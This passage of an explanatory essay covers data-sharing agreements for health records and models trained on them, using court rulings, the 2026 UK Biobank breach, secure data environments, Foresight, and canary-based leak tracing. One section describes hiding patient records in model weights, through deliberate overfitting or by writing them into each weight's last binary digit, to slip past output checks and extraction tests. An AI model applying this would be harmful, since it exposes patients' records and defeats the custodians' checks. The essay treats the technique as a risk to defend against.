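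In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion about memorized text under copyright law in *GEMA v OpenAI*. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models hold learned patterns, not copies. The court held that the lyrics were present in the weights and that this was itself a form of copying, and it upheld claims by GEMA, a music rights society, for an injunction and damages. The ruling was not final, and it doesn't decide whether weights are personal data. Applied to medical records, the same reasoning would mean that an output filter doesn't delete a memorized record, because the copy stays in the weights.

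A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice could also narrow the Board's position. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court ruled that data with names replaced by codes can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can realistically identify the people. Although the case was not about AI, the same logic suggests that a model might contain personal data for the hospital, which can match any output to its original records, but not for a distant company that cannot.

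In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the legal definition of personal data. It also proposed a rule for sensitive data that ends up in a model despite efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from reaching outputs or third parties, for example with a filter. The hospital could not use this exception, because it would be training on health records deliberately.

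In the UK, DARE UK warns that models trained in secure environments may count as personal data and fall under data protection law. A contractual duty to delete "all personal data" covers a leaking model under the Board's view but not under Hamburg's. A custodian anywhere can avoid this dispute with a contract that requires deletion of the records, the final weights, any added weights and every copy saved during training.

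### Which promises a recipient can keep

Once the agreement covers the weights, some clauses are ordinary instructions. Others promise a result that no current method can guarantee, or conduct that the custodian has no way of confirming:

| Promise about the model | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use it only for the approved project | Recipient can carry it out | It controls its own use |
| Give the weights only to named users | Recipient can carry it out | It decides whom to give them to |
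| Delete the weights it holds when the project ends | Recipient can carry it out | They are ordinary files, if it has kept track of them |
| Report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it | Recipient can carry it out | The deadline starts only when it notices |
| Release only a model that cannot reproduce records | Recipient can only attempt it | Tests cover only the attacks tried |
| Remove one participant's data without retraining | Recipient can only attempt it | Unlearning may leave the data recoverable |
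| Prevent any theft of the weights | Recipient can only attempt it | Security reduces the risk but cannot remove it |
| Leave no copy of the records or weights anywhere | Nobody can verify it | A copy on a private drive leaves no trace that an auditor could rely on finding |
| Never try to identify anyone | Nobody can verify it | A user can run the weights or search the records in private |
| Never train on customer data | Nobody outside the vendor can verify it | The customer sees neither the vendor's training data nor its logs |

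Even when nobody can verify compliance with a clause, honest recipients can learn from it what the custodian expects, and the custodian has grounds to act if a violation comes to light. But the custodian should not count such a clause as protection when it estimates the risk to patients.

When a recipient can't guarantee the result a clause demands, the clause works better if the custodian requires a specific task instead. The university could agree to run specified extraction tests and let the hospital decide whether to release the model, rather than promise that the model "cannot reproduce records". If a patient withdraws, the university could agree to retrain without that patient's summaries within 30 days and delete the old weights, rather than promise to remove the patient. The hospital can ask for evidence of both, such as the test results and the training log.

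## How well agreements hold in practice

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese website where people sell to each other, offered data on UK Biobank participants. Every institution with access to that data had signed an agreement not to pass it on. The oversight committee that UK Biobank set up afterwards published a detailed account in June, which shows what a data use agreement can achieve once others hold the data.

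### Three listings in China

UK Biobank learned of the sale on 14 April from an anonymous email, apparently sent by a researcher in China. Its staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, without names:

| What the listing offered | Where UK Biobank traced it | Explanation so far |
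|---|---|---|
| Data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of participant data | Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital | None |
| Participant data, including some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

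Screenshots were enough to identify the project for the first two listings. The second screenshot showed participant code numbers that UK Biobank had issued to the Beijing project. But the dataset on offer turned out to come from a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai, and nobody has explained how the Beijing numbers got into the listing.

Tracing the source would be even harder if someone trained a model on the records and sold access to it. The model might reproduce a participant's diagnoses without the code number, and UK Biobank would struggle to tell which project the diagnoses came from.

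The committee warns that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, which it had little chance to verify. It also doesn't know who stood to gain from the sales. An independent expert it appointed found that none of UK Biobank's monitoring had picked up the listings, and that it might never have known about them without the email.

### How the data left the platform

Since 2024, most researchers have had to analyse the data on UK Biobank's Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service designed to keep participants' records inside. The platform marked every file supplied by UK Biobank as non-downloadable. But researchers still needed to export their results, and no software or person checked whether a file of "results" contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people behind the three listings altered the supplied data and then exported it this way.

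Only the agreement and a training course were in place to prevent improper downloads. The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they happen. UK Biobank is now reviewing its logs back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete.

Vetting didn't help either. UK Biobank checks the background of everyone who applies for access, but according to the hospitals, the people who exported the data for the first and third listings had never been registered on the projects.

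### Copies that were already outside

From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank normally let researchers download the data to their own computers instead of keeping it on the platform, and about 1,500 institutions had permission to do so. About 700 institutions whose agreements have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. Some of them may have deleted the data and ignored the reminder. But confirmations are only statements and wouldn't prove much either, and the committee wants UK Biobank to audit a selection of them.

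Other copies are still legitimate. In April 2026, about 1,200 unfinished projects held downloaded data, and the last of them is due to end in April 2027. About 200 institutions also had exemptions from the ban on downloads.

These copies can leak by accident. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and researchers who upload it to sites such as GitHub sometimes include participants' data. Anyone can then copy the files before UK Biobank gets them removed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, the Oxford privacy researcher Luc Rocher says that UK Biobank data has leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". Rocher adds that it is too late to audit who holds the files that have already spread online.

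The threat of sanctions can make researchers more careful, but it can't stop someone from overlooking a file. The committee's more practical remedy is to keep the data off researchers' own computers, so they can't upload it by mistake.

### How much harm the sale did

UK Biobank judges that it contained the incident quickly. The data included no names or addresses. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought data through them. It puts the rate of anyone identifying participants without their cooperation below 1 in 500,000, counting only the cases it knows of.

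The belief that no data was sold is hard to verify. UK Biobank's contractor obtained participants' records linked to the third listing, and the lead researcher in Beijing contacted a seller and reviewed a dataset. The sellers could evidently supply the data, and no outsider knows whether they had already done so. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, told the Science Media Centre that swift action "prevented any data from being sold", but the evidence doesn't support so firm a statement.

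Some of the harm from the breach is certain. Participants who heard the news from the media before UK Biobank contacted them were especially upset, and the committee accepts that contacting everyone took too long. The response to the breach also disrupted the work of honest researchers. On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform, stopped every running analysis and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. Some later reported missed thesis deadlines and threats to funded projects.

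### Reopening the platform

UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. Over the summer, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, a message to researchers, announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to take out any results. A small manual checking service would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. (The committee's more detailed schedule has the automated checker ready between April and June.)

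According to *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank will reopen the platform only after outside experts judge it secure and the government bodies that supply health records approve it. UK Biobank also plans to block uploads from untrusted sources. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could return.

According to the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Collins said on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes the dataset as "reopening" in stages.

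UK Biobank will now readmit only institutions that have confirmed deletion for all their finished projects. This gives the 700 a much stronger reason to reply than another reminder would, but it won't motivate institutions that don't want to come back.

### Checking everything that leaves

A secure data environment uses software to enforce terms that an agreement can only state. Researchers who can't download participants' records can't sell them, lose them with a laptop or post them on GitHub. Many environments follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank also followed it, but checked outputs only by reviewing researchers' publications, after the files had left its systems.

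The missing safeguard is an airlock, a holding area where a person or program examines each file before releasing it. UK Biobank estimates that checking files by hand would require more than 80 full-time staff, so it wants software to make most of the decisions.

Rocher favours going further with platforms such as OpenSAFELY, where researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving the data. This makes it easier to see what each researcher has done. But Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster and declares an interest, says developing image-analysis models can take months even on specialised processors, and UK Biobank's platform can't support it. She wants exemptions to continue, which would leave some records on researchers' own machines.

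The committee states that an incident like this one "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place. That is reasonable for a file covering 500,000 people but doesn't hold for a single record, which someone can photograph on a screen. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, therefore argues that technical safeguards such as audit logs need to be combined with institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data after a custodian approves access.

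### Why weights are harder to check than a table

A checker can assess a table because each number in it has a meaning. Suppose a researcher wants to export a table showing the number of HIV patients on each of three wards. Two wards have 22 and 15 patients, and the researcher has hidden the third number because it is below five. If the table also gives a total of 40, anyone can work out that the hidden number is 3. To prevent this, UK Biobank tells researchers in its guidance to leave hidden numbers out of their totals. A trained checker or a program can apply such rules to every table in the same way.

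A single model weight has no readable meaning on its own, so searching the model file for a patient's phone number finds nothing even if the model can output it. A checker has to attack the model instead, which requires the original records, a comparison group and a lot of computing power.

Someone could also use model weights to smuggle records out. The exporters in China apparently passed off records as results, and a model file would disguise records better than an altered table. A dishonest researcher could train a model for so many passes that it reproduced the records when prompted. For example, Stibbe and colleagues' deliberately overfitted model perfectly recovered the random labels of its 1,000 patients.

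A cruder method is to write the records into the last binary digit of each weight, which would probably change the model's behaviour very little. Eight billion weights could carry 1 gigabyte this way, more than all the hospital's summaries. Extraction tests would not find the records, because the model would not have memorized them. Rounding the weights before release would destroy the hidden copy, but not anything the model had memorized during training.

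The hospital can make smuggling much harder by running the training itself. The university would submit its code, and the hospital's staff would read it, run it and keep the log. The remaining risk would be that an honestly trained model has memorized some patients' details.

Data custodians will face this problem more often. In *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data science, calls for disclosure control methods that can keep up with AI model training.

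### Foresight, a model that stayed inside

Work on a model can be paused while the model is still inside a secure environment, as happened with Foresight. Researchers trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment on the de-identified records of about 57 million people. The most detailed criticism comes from *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a post by medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records. The group says that the project was paused "for breaking the rules" and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. Without that report, outsiders can't check this explanation against the official one.

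According to medConfidential, the project's 2026 preprint contains no results from the environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. If so, the preprint can't show whether the model memorized patients' records, since privacy test results would have needed the same check. The group also asks what the project based its earlier public claims of success on.

Because the weights never left the environment, a pause could stop all use of the model. UK Biobank has no such control over the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. But an airlock controls only what leaves the environment. If medConfidential is right about the reason for the pause, researchers broke the rules on using patients' data inside the environment, and it did not prevent them.

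The group would let researchers build and test models inside an environment but take out only their findings, such as which patients benefit from a drug. It objects to large models because they "embed patient data in the model itself in a way no one can check". This goes too far, since audits with left-out patients and planted labels can detect strong memorization. But a finding is still far easier to check, because other doctors can read, question and test it. The drawback is that the hypothetical hospital wants to share its model, and other hospitals would get only the findings.

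### Finding out what a vendor did with the data

A hospital that sends text to an outside AI service relies on promises about a system it can't inspect. It can test some of those promises by planting canaries in its prompts and watching for them to surface. The security researcher HD Moore did this in November 2026 with nearly two million canaries. The method tests how a service handles its inputs, not whether a model has memorized them. A canary can leak through a log file or a subcontractor even if no model was trained on it. And if none surfaces, the vendor may still have kept the prompts.

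Without a canary, it is very hard to show that shared data influenced an output. If a vendor's model produced a case that closely resembled one of the hospital's patients, the resemblance would prove little, because many patients have similar histories. Only the vendor can see the training data and logs that could show where the case came from. A canary, such as a random 12-digit number that the hospital had planted in a single prompt, would be much stronger evidence if the model reproduced it, because the model would be very unlikely to produce that number by chance.

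### What the hospital gets from an agreement

An agreement helps the hospital choose whom to trust. UK Biobank requires institutions to show a record of genuine health research, and it screens them and their researchers against sanctions lists. Applicants who can't explain their project or won't accept an audit drop out before they receive any data.

The threat of losing access also gives institutions a reason to comply. After the breach, UK Biobank banned the hospitals it had linked to the three listings, and it is closing the other projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji. A university with dozens of projects would want to avoid that. The threat is less likely to deter a temporary employee with a borrowed login, who has no project to lose. Most of the people a ban harms are colleagues who did nothing wrong.

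When someone breaks the terms of an agreement, the custodian has grounds to act. UK Biobank could demand explanations, deletion of the data and removal of the listings because the hospitals had signed an agreement. Britain's data protection regulator is separately looking into whether anyone committed a criminal offence.

These measures did not prevent the leak, detect it or recover the data. A stranger's email revealed the breach. New listings appeared while Alibaba was removing the first ones, and an agreement cannot compel someone who never signed it to return a file. For those purposes, the hospital needs technical controls in place before it shares any data.

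If the hospital gives the weights to several universities, it could train each copy with different canaries. If a copy then turned up online, the hospital could use the canaries to tell which university had received it, much as UK Biobank used code numbers to identify particular projects. This would identify the source only after the leak, and it requires a separate training run for each recipient. If the hospital publishes the weights for anyone to download, a copy online is no longer a breach, and the hospital has no agreement with most of the people who use it.
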